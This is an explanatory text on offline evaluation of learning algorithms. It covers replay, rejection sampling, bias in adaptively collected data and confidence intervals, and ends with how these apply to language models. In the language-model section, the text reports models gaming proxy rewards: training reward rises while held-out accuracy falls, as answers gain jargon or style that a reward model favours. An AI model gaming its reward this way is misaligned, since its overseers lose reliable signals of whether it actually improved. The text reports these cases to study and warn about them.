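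Uniform logging matters because uneven logging distorts the sample. Suppose half of a site's visitors are sports fans, who click on a sports article 10% of the time, while other visitors click on it 2% of the time. The logging policy showed the article to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others. If an algorithm always picks this article, 90% of its kept events come from fans, and replay gives a click rate of 9.2% instead of the true 6%. An analyst who knows the logging probabilities can correct this by rejection sampling, keeping all the matching events from other visitors but only one in nine from fans. This restores the balance but keeps only 10% of the log, compared with 50% under uniform logging.

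The result of one replay may still be far from the algorithm's average performance, however long the log is. Li and colleagues describe an algorithm that looks at its first context and then, with equal probability, either always picks an action with reward 1 or always picks one with reward 0. Its expected reward is 0.5 per round, but every run averages 0 or 1. Agent G has a milder version of this problem, since its reward depends on which action it commits to. To estimate the average, the analyst has to split the log into parts and replay the algorithm on each, which makes every simulated run shorter.

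### The test on Yahoo's front page

Li and colleagues tested replay on a panel that highlighted one of about 20 current news articles. The site picked the article at random for one group of visitors, which produced about 40 million events over ten days in November 2009. They first replayed the sequence of articles that a live system had served to another group. The click rates from replay were very close to the live rates each day.

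They then compared three models that changed as new clicks came in. One showed everyone the most popular article, another showed the most popular article within each of 18 age and gender groups, and the third predicted clicks from each visitor's characteristics. Each model served its own group of live visitors, with about two million or more views a day.

The site sometimes forced an article into the panel without recording this, so the replayed and live click rates could not match exactly. Li and colleagues therefore divided each model's replayed rate by its live rate and checked whether this ratio was the same for different models on the same day. They plotted one model's daily ratios against another's and fitted a line, whose slope would ideally be 1. The slope was 1.019 for the two popularity models over 16 days, and 1.113 for the simplest and the most personalized model over 18 days.

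These results support using replay to compare algorithms, but not when their performance is close. A slope of 1.113 means that a comparison of two models could be off by about 11%. That is more than the 9.5% by which LinUCB, a contextual algorithm, beat a simple ε-greedy algorithm in a separate replay. The live models also learned from the visitors who saw random articles, so the experiment did not fully test how an algorithm's own choices affect what it learns.

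Replay also makes a changing environment seem to change faster. If an article attracts 100,000 visits before it goes out of date, an algorithm choosing among 20 articles gets only about 5,000 of those visits in replay. It has less time to learn than it would have on the live site, which penalizes algorithms that need a lot of data. A longer log would not help, because the later events concern different articles. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) calls this "time acceleration" and gives it as the most likely reason an algorithm that ignored visitors' characteristics won a public news recommendation contest judged by replay.

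### Tasks with several steps

In a task with several steps, each logged event also has to start from the state the simulated agent is in. Mandel and colleagues developed three methods for this.

The **queue-based evaluator** sorts the logged steps into a shuffled queue for each combination of state and action. When the algorithm picks an action, it receives the reward and next state from the first remaining step in the matching queue. The simulation ends if that queue is empty. Suppose a log of the two-action bandit contains 500 rounds of each action. Agent U could run for all 1,000 rounds. Agent G could run for 510, with ten rounds of the action it drops and 500 of the other. Ordinary replay on a random log of that size would give each agent about 500 rounds.

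**Per-state rejection sampling** keeps one queue per state and accepts the next logged step with probability

π(a|s) / (M × b(a|s))

where π is the algorithm's current policy, b is the logging policy and M is the largest value of π(a|s)/b(a|s) for any action in that state. If the logging policy picks A and B equally often and the algorithm currently picks A with probability 0.9, M is 1.8. The method then accepts every logged A and one in nine logged Bs, or 56% of steps overall. It uses data efficiently when the algorithm randomizes in much the same way as the logging policy.

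**Per-episode rejection sampling** applies the same test to whole trajectories, using the product of the ratios. With the same policies, it accepts 31% of two-step trajectories but only one in 127,000 with 20 steps. It also accepts few trajectories when the learner is deterministic. If the logging policy chose uniformly among 10 actions at each of 5 steps, it accepts one trajectory in 100,000, so a million logged trajectories give the learner about ten episodes.

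| Method | Needs the logging probabilities? | Needs known Markov states? |
|---|---|---|
| Queue-based | No | Yes |
| Per-state rejection sampling | Yes | Yes |
| Per-episode rejection sampling | Yes | No |

The queue-based evaluator can use data from a deterministic logging policy, or from doctors whose action probabilities nobody recorded, but it still needs examples of every action the algorithm tries.

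Under all three methods, as long as the simulation continues, each new piece of experience has the distribution it would have had in the real environment, given everything so far. The average learning curve can still be biased, because some runs end sooner than others. Suppose the logging policy picked one action 99% of the time and the algorithm picks it half the time. Runs in which the algorithm picks the common action more often last longer, so they make up more of the later part of the average curve. If that action also gives higher reward, the curve is too high.

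Mandel and colleagues remove this bias with a version of per-episode sampling that keeps M fixed. Every logged episode then has the same chance of acceptance, so a run's length no longer depends on how well it is going. But this version usually accepts very few episodes. A simpler precaution is to report only the part of the curve that nearly all runs reach.

The methods were tested on data from 11,550 players of Treefrog Treasure, a game that teaches fractions. The algorithm chose among 11 ways to adjust the next problems, and its reward depended on how much players learned and whether they kept playing. With four-step episodes and an algorithm that randomized its choices, per-episode sampling simulated an average of 261 episodes before the data ran out, compared with 174 for per-state sampling. Even the better method therefore produced a learning curve only about 2% as long as the log.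 When the algorithm did not randomize, all three methods performed about equally well.

The order reversed on RiverSwim, a small artificial task with six states and 20-step episodes. From 10,000 logged episodes, per-episode sampling accepted only a few, while the state-based methods simulated many more. In another test, the policy chose actions at random, as the logging policy had. Per-episode sampling accepted all 10,000 episodes when given the policy's action probabilities, but none when given only the actions the policy had drawn.

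Real observations, such as camera images, rarely repeat exactly, so most queues would contain only one item. Tang and colleagues trained a neural network to group similar observations into states and then used per-state rejection sampling. They tested this on a small grid that the agent had to cross, with a million logged steps from a random policy. The simulation of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, typically lasted about 80,000 steps, and its learning curve stayed close to the real one. Simulations that ignored the state or the action probabilities lasted 250,000 steps, but their errors were more than five times as large. The network also wrongly merged some distant squares of the grid, so the simulated agent could make jumps that were impossible in the actual grid.

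### Getting more from the log

If the logging policy rarely took some action, strict rejection sampling discards most of the data on the other actions to keep the proportions right. Suppose the logging policy took one action 1% of the time and each of the others at least 10% of the time. For a learner that does not randomize, an unbiased evaluation can use only 1% of the log. Accepting the other actions ten times as often would make the simulated run up to ten times longer, but rounds in which the learner picks the rare action would appear only a tenth as often as they should.

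Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, in *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*, accept a little of this bias to get longer runs. The algorithm learns only from accepted events, but every event, including rejected ones, contributes a doubly robust estimate of the reward the algorithm's current policy would earn.

They tested the method on an algorithm that learned to sort news stories into four topics over 300 rounds. Strict rejection sampling had a typical error of 0.018, and a reward model alone had 0.033. Allowing a small bias reduced the error to 0.009, but allowing more raised it to 0.095. Strict rejection sampling produced only one complete 300-round run from a log of about 32,000 events, and no 500-round runs.

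*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015), a longer treatment of the method, describes the bias as small and controllable. Controlling it is important because each distorted round also affects what the algorithm does later. Dudík and colleagues' worst-case bound on the error in total reward over T rounds is

T(T + 1)/2 × ε/(1 − ε)

where ε measures the distortion in a single round. With ε = 0.001 and 300 rounds, the bound is about 45, or 0.15 per round. Coba's *RejectionCB*, a software version of the method, is unbiased only if the analyst turns this extra acceptance off and the rewards do not change over time.

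Importance weighting is another way to use every event. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, sets this as an exercise for data logged by choosing uniformly among K actions. When the algorithm's choice matches the log, it receives K times the logged reward, and otherwise it receives 0. These rewards are correct on average, and a million events give a million rounds. But the rewards range from 0 to K instead of 0 to 1, so the analyst has to change the algorithm to cope with the extra noise. The resulting curve shows how the modified algorithm learns from noisy rewards, so it doesn't show how the original would have learned from real ones.

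Exact matching fails when the action is a number, such as a price or a dose, because the logged action and the algorithm's choice are almost never identical. Kruijswijk, Parvinen and Kaptein (2019), in *Exploring Offline Policy Evaluation for the Continuous-Armed Bandit Problem*, accept an event if the two are within a distance δ of each other. For actions between 0 and 1, δ = 0.05 keeps about 10% of the log and δ = 0.25 about half. The logged reward then comes from a slightly different action than the one the algorithm chose. If the reward for action a falls by (a − 0.5)² around the best action, 0.5, an algorithm that has found the best action appears to lose 0.0008 per round with the smaller δ and 0.021 with the larger. Kruijswijk and colleagues therefore use the results to rank algorithms rather than to predict their rewards, and the ranking was fairly consistent in their simulations.

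### Simulators fitted to the log

An analyst can also fit a model of the environment to the log, as some direct methods do, and let the algorithm learn in that simulator. This uses all the data, and the simulation can run for as long as the analyst likes. But the model's bias is a greater risk when evaluating a learning algorithm than when evaluating a fixed policy close to the logging policy, because the algorithm explores actions that are rare in the log.

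Suppose an action leads to a valuable state 5% of the time, and the log contains a single attempt, which succeeded. A simulator that copies the observed frequencies makes success certain, so the algorithm reaches the valuable state on its first attempt instead of after an average of 20. If the logged attempt had failed, the simulated algorithm could never reach the state through that action.

Mandel and colleagues saw a large error of this kind on SixArms, an artificial task with seven states and six actions. They used simulators built from logs of 100 episodes to predict an algorithm's total reward. The predictions were fairly accurate at first but soon became very poor, because the algorithm learned much faster in the simulator than in the real task. Per-state rejection sampling was much more accurate, and it stopped when the data ran out. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the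 learning curve from a simulator fitted to about 135,000 logged steps diverged from the true curve after about 20,000 steps. The simulated curve stayed smooth after that, so an analyst without access to the real environment would have had no obvious warning.

### When the early part is enough

The early part of a learning curve can favor the wrong algorithm. Replaying a random log of 1,000 events would give agents U and G about 500 rounds each, and at that point G is ahead by about 30. U overtakes G only after about 2,650 rounds, so each simulated run would need about 5,300 events to show this. The analyst would also need many runs, because G's results vary so much.

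The early part of a learning algorithm's run is enough if the question is how to begin with little data. *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (Pillai, 2026) used data from a large randomized advertising trial to compare an algorithm that learns while it spends the budget with methods that first fit a model to past data. The learning algorithm worked from the first user, while the other methods needed about 7,500 past observations before they became the better choice.

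Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, use replay for a similarly limited purpose at the online marketplace Thumbtack, where an algorithm chooses which notification to send. They evaluate fixed policies with doubly robust estimation and use replay to see which reward signal the algorithm learns from fastest. Two signals can look equally good in OPE even when the algorithm learns faster from one because it arrives more often. With five possible messages, replay keeps only about a fifth of the log, so Lee and colleagues rely on the shape and order of the learning curves rather than their heights. They treat a good result only as a reason to run a live test.

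## What can a learning agent's data say about a fixed policy?

A learning agent's log can show how good a fixed policy is, provided the agent kept trying the actions the policy takes. For example, a company might let a bandit algorithm choose its advertisements and then want to know how well each one works. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical challenges in the field, estimating a policy's value is the most common goal of statistical inference from such data.

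Most OPE methods assume that the logged trajectories are independent samples from one logging policy. A learning agent changes its policy in response to earlier rewards, so the rewards determine which actions it tries again, and each trajectory depends on the ones before it. This dependence causes the difficulty, since using many logging policies would do little harm if they were all fixed in advance.

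### Why the averages are too low

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, A and B, once each. A third toss goes to whichever coin did better, or to one picked at random if they tie. Counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, coin A's average depends on the first two tosses as follows:

| First two tosses | Who gets the third toss? | Expected final average of A |
|---|---|---|
| A heads, B tails | A | 0.75 |
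| A tails, B heads | B | 0 |
| Both heads | A or B, at random | 0.875 |
| Both tails | A or B, at random | 0.125 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the expected average is 1.75/4 = 0.4375, although the coin is fair. The same holds for B. A is more likely to get another toss if it starts with heads, and that toss tends to pull its average down toward 0.5. If it starts with tails, it often gets no second toss, so its average stays at 0.

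Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that the expected average of every option's results is at or below its true mean whenever two conditions hold. First, a higher average for an option must make the agent more inclined to pick it again. Second, when the agent passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks. Greedy and ε-greedy agents and a version of UCB all meet both conditions.

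Agent G's log has the same bias. In the 19% of runs where G drops the better action, that action's ten trials average 0.44. In the other runs, 980 more trials bring its average to almost exactly 0.60. Over all runs, the better action averages 0.571 instead of its true 0.6, and the worse action averages 0.371 instead of 0.4. The two biases happen to be equal here, so the estimated difference is still correct, but they often aren't. When Nie and colleagues simulated a version of UCB, the best option's bias soon disappeared while the others' persisted, which would make the best option's lead look too large.

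A simple remedy is to average only a number of trials fixed in advance, such as the first toss of each coin or G's first ten trials of each action. These averages are unbiased, but the analyst discards 980 of G's 1,000 rounds.

### Weighting by the recorded probabilities

Importance weights can remove the bias without discarding data if every option always has some chance of being chosen. Suppose the coin that did better in the first round now gets the third toss with probability 0.9 instead of always. The analyst divides the result of the third toss by the probability of choosing that coin, and gives the other coin a score of 0. If A did worse in the first round, it has a 10% chance of getting the third toss. If it is tossed, it has a 50% chance of heads, and heads scores 1/0.1 = 10. Its expected score is 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5, which equals its true probability of heads. The average of A's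 first toss and this score is unbiased, but in an unusual run it can be as high as 5, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

Under the original rule, the losing coin has no chance of a third toss, so weighting cannot help. The weighted estimate still averages 0.4375.

Even when weighting removes the bias, the estimate may not follow the normal distribution that standard confidence intervals assume. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two equally good actions, whose rewards have mean 0 and variance 1. In the first half of the experiment, the agent picks each action with probability 0.5. In the second half, it picks the action with the higher average reward so far with probability 0.9.

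A weighted reward has a variance of 1 divided by the action's probability. This is 2 in the first half of the experiment. In the second half, it is about 1.1 if the agent favors the action and 10 if it does not. Averaged over the experiment, the variance per round is about 1.6 in half the runs and 6 in the other half, so the estimates follow a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one. A longer experiment does not remove the mixture, because the actions are equally good and chance always decides which one the agent favors. The distribution was still visibly not normal with a million rounds.

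Hadad and colleagues' solution is to give less weight to rounds in which the agent was unlikely to pick the action. They compute a doubly robust score for each round, multiply it by a further weight h, and divide the total by the sum of these weights. The simplest choice is

h = √(probability of choosing the action in that round)

The variance of a score is roughly proportional to 1 over the probability. Weighting multiplies that variance by h², which equals the probability, so every round contributes about the same variance to the weighted sum, whichever action the agent favored. As the experiment gets longer, the estimate's small bias disappears, and its error divided by its standard error becomes approximately normal. A second version reduces the weight of unlikely rounds more sharply, which gives narrower intervals.

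The guarantee requires the probability of choosing an action in round t to fall no faster than t^(−α), for some α below 1. This rules out agents with logarithmic regret, which try poor actions too rarely, but it allows other agents with sublinear regret.

In simulations with three actions and up to 100,000 rounds, an agent used Thompson sampling but kept each action's probability in round t above t^(−0.7)/3. When the actions differed clearly, the worst one received only about 50 trials. About 95% of the normal 95% intervals around the adaptively weighted estimates still contained the true value. Intervals around the ordinary averages contained it far too rarely when the actions were equal or nearly so. But the ordinary average often had the smaller squared error, especially when the actions differed clearly, so it can be the better choice for someone who wants a single estimate rather than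 an interval.

UCB does not randomize, so it provides no probabilities to weight by. For such agents, Hadad and colleagues suggest wider intervals. These remain valid whenever the experiment stops, but they require a known limit on the rewards or their variance. More recently, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that algorithms like UCB can support valid inference as well as efficient exploration. Over a long run, UCB tries two equally good actions about equally often, whereas Thompson sampling may favor either one by chance. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) likewise identifies convergence of the agent's policy as a central condition for valid inference.

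### When the best action depends on the person

In a contextual bandit, the log may contain plenty of data on an action for some people and very little for others. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (Zhan, Hadad and colleagues, 2021) simulates a treatment that is best for 60% of people and inferior for the rest. As the agent learns, it gives this treatment more often to the first group and less often to the second. Estimating the value of giving it to everyone requires data on both groups. Estimates from a model fitted to the log were far too low on average, while the standard doubly robust estimate was unbiased but sometimes very far off.

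Zhan and colleagues let the weight of each round depend on the person as well as the time. They tested one version that keeps the variance stable, as in the earlier method, and another that aims for the smallest variance. On 86 public datasets converted into bandit problems, adaptive weighting reduced the typical error on most and halved it on many. Weights that depended on the person did better than those that did not, and the minimum-variance version usually did best.

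The most accurate estimate did not always have the most reliable interval. In a simulation with four treatments and up to 7,000 people, Zhan and colleagues estimated how much a personalized policy gained over giving everyone the same treatment. The 95% intervals from both kinds of weights had the intended coverage when the best treatment differed between people, but when all treatments were equally good, only the intervals from weights that ignored personal differences did. The simulated agent's treatment probabilities fell faster than the theorem allows, so the theorem does not guarantee the good coverage seen in this experiment.

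### Tasks with several steps

*Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (Madhow, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) extends the problem to Markov decision processes with a limited number of states. The paper uses the direct method, fitting a model of the environment to the log.

Their proof imagines a separate tape for each combination of step, state and action, with the outcomes already written on it in random order. Whenever the agent takes that action, it reads the next outcome. The agent's learning affects how far it reads along each tape but not what is on it. An error bound that holds for every possible stopping point therefore also holds for the learning agent, and covering all these points adds only a logarithmic factor. The main part of the bound is

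Σ d_π(s, a) × √(Var[V(s′)] / n(s, a))

The sum runs over all steps, states and actions. Here d_π(s, a) is the probability that the target policy reaches state s and takes action a at that step, n(s, a) is how often the log contains that pair at that step, and the variance measures how much the value of the next state depends on chance. The log therefore has to contain many visits to the state-action pairs that the target policy often reaches and where the next state's value varies most.

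These visits have to occur in the actual log. Madhow and colleagues construct an agent that explores well in half of its runs and badly in the other half, so it explores adequately on average. But when rewards lie between −1 and 1, any estimation method has an error above 0.5 with probability above 1/4 on some task of this kind. Analysts should therefore check the visit counts in their own log instead of relying on the algorithm's average behavior.

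To isolate the effect of learning, Madhow and colleagues ran a UCB-style agent 10,000 times and then collected fresh trajectories with the same sequences of policies. The two kinds of data gave errors of indistinguishable size. The learning agent's data seemed to give lower estimates for a poor target policy, but the evidence was weak.

*Online V-Learning with Adaptive Longitudinal Data* (Ganesaraman and Kosorok, November 2026) provides confidence intervals for health apps that update their policy in batches. The app pools data from all its patients to choose the next policy, so one patient's results affect another's treatment. The method estimates the value function from one-step errors, weighted by the recorded action probabilities. If the value function has exactly the assumed form, these errors average 0 whatever policy collected the data. The usual standard error formula then remains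 valid as the number of patients grows, without additional weights.

In simulations with 25 to 250 patients, 92% to 96% of the 95% intervals contained the true value of the learned policy. Each figure comes from only 100 runs, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. With 250 patients and 36 decisions each, the estimate was typically off by about 0.2, for a policy with a value of about 6. The theory requires that there be a single best policy and that every treatment keep a minimum probability of being offered, so it does not cover an app that eventually stops offering a treatment.

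### Low regret or accurate comparisons

An agent that rarely takes worse actions has little data on how much worse they are. Suppose the gap between two actions is Δ and the agent tries the worse one T times. Its regret is ΔT, and the error in the estimated gap is at least about σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Halving this minimum error takes four times as many trials of the worse action, and therefore four times the regret.

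Simchi-Levi and Wang (2025), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, prove that no design can escape this trade-off across all tasks. For any learning algorithm and any method of estimating the gap,

largest value over all tasks of (error × √regret) ≥ a positive constant

Simchi-Levi and Wang's design lets the experimenter choose a point on this frontier. After ruling out an action as the best, it keeps choosing that action in round t with probability proportional to t^(−α). They show in an online appendix that regret over n rounds grows roughly as n^(1−α), while the error shrinks as n^(−(1−α)/2). With α = 0, the error shrinks as fast as in an ordinary randomized trial, but regret is linear. With α = 1, regret is only logarithmic, but their result no longer guarantees that the error shrinks. In their simulations, the average estimate was close to the truth at every setting, but individual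 estimates varied more as α increased.

For a trial with 1,000 patients and cure rates of 60% and 40%, the trade-off looks like this:

| Patients given the worse treatment | Expected cures lost | Approximate 95% margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | ±31 points |
| 50 | 10 | ±14 points |
| 100 | 20 | ±10 points |
| 500 | 100 | ±6 points |

With ten patients on the worse treatment, the trial could not reliably show that the other treatment is better. A health service deciding whether a 20-point improvement justifies a higher price or worse side effects would learn very little. Raising the number from 10 to 100 means 18 fewer cures but cuts the margin of error by two-thirds. Adding another 400 patients means 80 fewer cures and reduces the margin by only four more points. Giving each treatment a modest minimum share of patients therefore provides most of the information of an equal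 split, with far fewer cures lost.

The right share of patients to assign to the worse treatment also depends on the size of the trial. Suppose planners give equal weight to the average loss per patient and the standard error of the worse treatment's estimated cure rate, and minimize their sum. They would assign the worse treatment to about 114 of 1,000 patients (11.4%), but to about 11,400 of a million (1.1%). The minimum sum falls in proportion to N^(−1/3), where N is the number of patients. Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026) find the same rate in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* for the designs they propose to balance estimation against regret. Equal weighting is a value judgment, and planners may reasonably put more weight on accuracy when a trial informs the care of millions.

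Adaptive experiments can also give more accurate estimates than an equal split if they are designed for accuracy. Lin and colleagues consider assigning more people to the options with the most variable results. If the standard deviations are 1 and 3, an equal split gives a total squared error of 20/N across the two averages, while assigning a quarter of the people to the first option and the rest to the second gives 16/N. The experimenter usually has to estimate the standard deviations from a pilot stage, but Lin and colleagues show that the method can still be more accurate than an equal split, even in fairly small experiments. With cure rates of 60% and 40%, the standard deviations are equal, so an unequal split would not improve accuracy.

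*Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) proves a similar trade-off between regret and accuracy for trials in which one participant's treatment affects others, as with a vaccine. *Beyond ATE* (Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi, 2025) adds participants' privacy as a third goal that conflicts with the other two.

If a trial has to inform later policy, the minimum probability of assigning each treatment needs to be set before the trial starts, because no later analysis can recover data on a treatment that patients stopped receiving. These minimums mean that some patients will receive a treatment that already looks worse. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021), which developed another method for computing confidence intervals from such experiments, therefore calls for them to follow the same ethical guidelines as ordinary randomized trials.

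## How do these measures apply to language models?

A language model is a policy. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes a reply by sampling one token after another. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve models that have already learned to predict text, for example by rewarding them for solving a mathematics problem or fixing a program.

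### What counts as an action

The most detailed description treats each token as an action. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens written so far. The next state is the same text with one more token, and the reward comes when the reply is complete. An evaluator who cares only about complete replies can instead treat the whole reply as one action, which makes the task a contextual bandit.

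Agents that use tools act over several turns. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model reads an instruction and a web page, writes a command such as a search or a click, and receives the next page. Each command is an action, and the whole shopping session is the trajectory. The environment matters much more here because it has to supply a new page after each command.

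A language model's policy depends on its weights, prompt, tools, stored memory and temperature (which controls how random the sampling is). A tester has to fix all of these to freeze the policy.

### Training reward and held-out scores

During reinforcement learning, developers plot the average reward of the replies the model is learning from. This curve shows the online return. Developers also save checkpoints and test them on held-out tasks, which is rollout evaluation.

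The training and test curves often differ in more than exploration. In one experiment in *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on 1,460 mathematics problems at a temperature of 1.0, using answers from versions of itself about four updates old. The tests used 60 competition problems at a temperature of 0.6, with 32 answers to each. Because of such differences, a gap between the curves doesn't prove overfitting, though curves that move in opposite directions are a clear warning.

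*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports such a case from a model trained on legal reasoning:

| Training step | Training reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

With 84 examples, the standard error of each accuracy is about five percentage points, so the first drop could be due to chance. A larger comparison on 320 held-out examples rules out chance. The trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only four changed from wrong to right. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

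The reward here was a proxy for correctness. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes a more extreme failure with process reward models, which are trained to judge the steps of an argument. With one of them, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. With another, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. To find out what the reward model was responding to, the researchers reworded the answers without changing their meaning. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for about 43% of the gain.

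Training reward can also mislead when the task has a checkable answer. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles with GRPO, a widely used algorithm, and with a variant that regularly discarded most of each change to the weights. Standard GRPO earned clearly higher training rewards, but the two were almost equal on the test puzzles. The variant did worse on a safety benchmark, which neither the training rewards nor the puzzle test scores would have shown.

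Such gaps do not always appear. In *GrammarRL* (2026), the training and test curves of a small Llama model stayed close throughout. A model can also get worse while its training curve shows little change. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs, the reward fell only from 0.430 to 0.403 over about 150 updates, but the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3%.

### Why losses in training seldom matter

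A wrong answer to a practice problem wastes only computing time, as does a part dropped by a simulated robot arm. A model also usually handles far more requests after training than it answers problems during training. Hu and colleagues' longest run had 6,000 updates with 128 answers each, or 768,000 answers in total. If the finished model then handled 100 million requests, raising its success rate by one percentage point would produce a million more successes, which is more than the model could have lost by getting every training problem wrong.

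The argument holds only if training happens in a sandbox. If the agent sends real emails or spends real money during training, its mistakes harm people, and the developer should count those mistakes.

### Agents that learn after release

Online return matters again when an assistant learns from the work it does for its users. Some save notes or reusable instructions, and others update their weights. In both cases, users receive the early, clumsy attempts as well as the later ones.

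Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, built a test for this called DEAL. It has a stream of 1,800 AI research tasks and another of 2,000 office tasks. The agent attempts each task once and receives one score and a written comment from a simulated user. The main measure compares the learning agent with a frozen copy of its initial state on the same T tasks:

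average gain = (1/T) × Σ (learning agent's score − frozen agent's score)

This resembles regret with the sign reversed and the frozen agent in place of the best policy. The frozen agent's score is easy to obtain, unlike the best policy's. After the stream ends, Tan and colleagues also test the final agent on 200 held-out tasks of each kind.

One study compared four ways of learning, using the small model Gemma4-E4B-IT. CASCADE retrieves successful past cases as examples, and EvoSkill turns feedback into reusable instructions. REINFORCE++ updates the weights after each live attempt. SRE, the study's own method, also updates the weights but adds further practice between tasks.

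| Method | Research: gain during use | Research: final score | Office: gain during use | Office: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| SRE | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

On the research tasks, EvoSkill finished with a better agent than CASCADE but performed worse along the way. On the office tasks, REINFORCE++ scored about 880 points less in total than the frozen agent over the stream, but ended 4.3 points per task better. If later tasks resembled the held-out ones, it would recover the loss in about 205 tasks. EvoSkill would need nearly 20,000, and its final advantage of 0.7 points is small enough to be due to chance.

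SRE came first on both measures because its exploration doesn't burden the user. After each live task, it makes seven more attempts from a saved copy of the starting files. The original model writes a scoring guide based on the user's feedback and grades these attempts, and SRE bases its update on the grades.

Tan and colleagues analyze when the extra attempts help by considering the attempt with the highest grade. Its simple regret is the sum of two parts:

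(best possible score − expected best of K attempts) + (expected best of K attempts − expected score of the attempt chosen)

More attempts reduce the first part, and grading errors add to the second. If each grade is off by at most ε, ignoring any error shared by all attempts, the second part is at most 2ε. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3. The chance that at least one of seven succeeds is 0.92, so the first part falls from 0.70 to 0.08. The extra attempts are then sure to help if ε is below about 0.31.

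DEAL's users are simulated and comment on every task, which Tan and colleagues call an idealized simplification. Real users may say nothing or give misleading feedback. SRE still beat the frozen agent on held-out tasks in a short test where the feedback was misleading with probability 0.8.

Other benchmarks score a whole stream of tasks. *AgentStream* (2026) reveals tasks one at a time and reports the net gain or loss from accumulated experience. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) uses streams of 21 to 44 related tasks, such as bug reports from one software project, and compares each agent with one that remembers nothing. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on professional tasks and controls how often they receive feedback and may revise their work.

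*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) gives agents five episodes of each web or household task and averages success over all of them. An agent that fails twice and then succeeds three times scores 60%, although scoring only the last episode would give it 100%. Because each task repeats, an agent can improve by remembering what worked, whereas in DEAL it has to apply what it learned to a new task.

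### Why importance weights fail on long text

A developer may want to use logs from an old model to estimate how a new one would have performed. Importance weighting is rarely a good way to do this, because a reply's weight is a product with one factor for every token.

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much two policies with the same weights can differ. One policy was the model given only a problem, and the other was the same model given the problem, its earlier attempt and a written critique of that attempt. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the two policies' log probabilities for the same text differed by an average of 0.129 per token and 142 per answer.

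A difference of 0.129 makes one policy 14% more likely than the other to write a given token. The two averages imply answers of about 1,100 tokens, and over that length the ratio compounds to about 10⁶². If one policy's answers were used as the logged data for evaluating the other, almost every weight would be practically zero.

The weights also vary greatly from one answer to the next. Zhang and colleagues note that if the log ratios of different tokens are independent, their variances add. Song and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.55 for the log ratio per token, which under independence would grow to about 18 over 1,100 tokens. Two answers whose log weights are one standard deviation apart would then have weights that differ by a factor of more than 80 million.

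The usual ways to reduce the variance of importance sampling don't help much with language models. Per-decision weighting changes nothing when the only reward comes at the end, and state ratios don't help when each state contains the entire history. Importance sampling also requires token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

Song and colleagues found that dropping the importance weights during training made learning more stable and improved the final results. The resulting bias can be acceptable in training because tests will show whether the model improved. In evaluation, however, dropping the weights gives an estimate of the old policy's value rather than the new one's.

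### Simulating the environment's replies

One alternative is the direct method, with a learned model of the environment in place of the real one. Liu and colleagues' version for agents, called ADWM, works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each logged observation, such as a web page, into a list of numbers.
2. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, learns to produce the numbers for the next observation from the history and the latest action.
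3. A small adapter converts these numbers into a form that the new agent can read.
4. The new agent chooses an action, the diffusion model generates the next observation, and the two alternate until the episode ends.
5. Another part of the system predicts the reward at each step. The estimate is the average total over many simulated episodes.

In simulators that write text token by token, one early mistake affects the rest of the page. Generating each observation as a whole avoids this, but mistakes can still carry over from one page to the next.

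ADWM also steers the simulation toward observations after which the new agent's later actions would be more probable. This could distort the simulated environment, because a real website's response to a click does not depend on which agent clicked. In a small test on WebShop, however, removing the steering cut the rank correlation with the true values from 0.90 to 0.30.

Liu and colleagues tested ADWM on question answering, simulated science experiments, household tasks and WebShop. For household tasks and WebShop, the logs came mainly from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the target policies were based on models that others had trained further for the task. To vary the policies' quality, they replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each target model's actions with random ones. They then ran every policy to find its true value.

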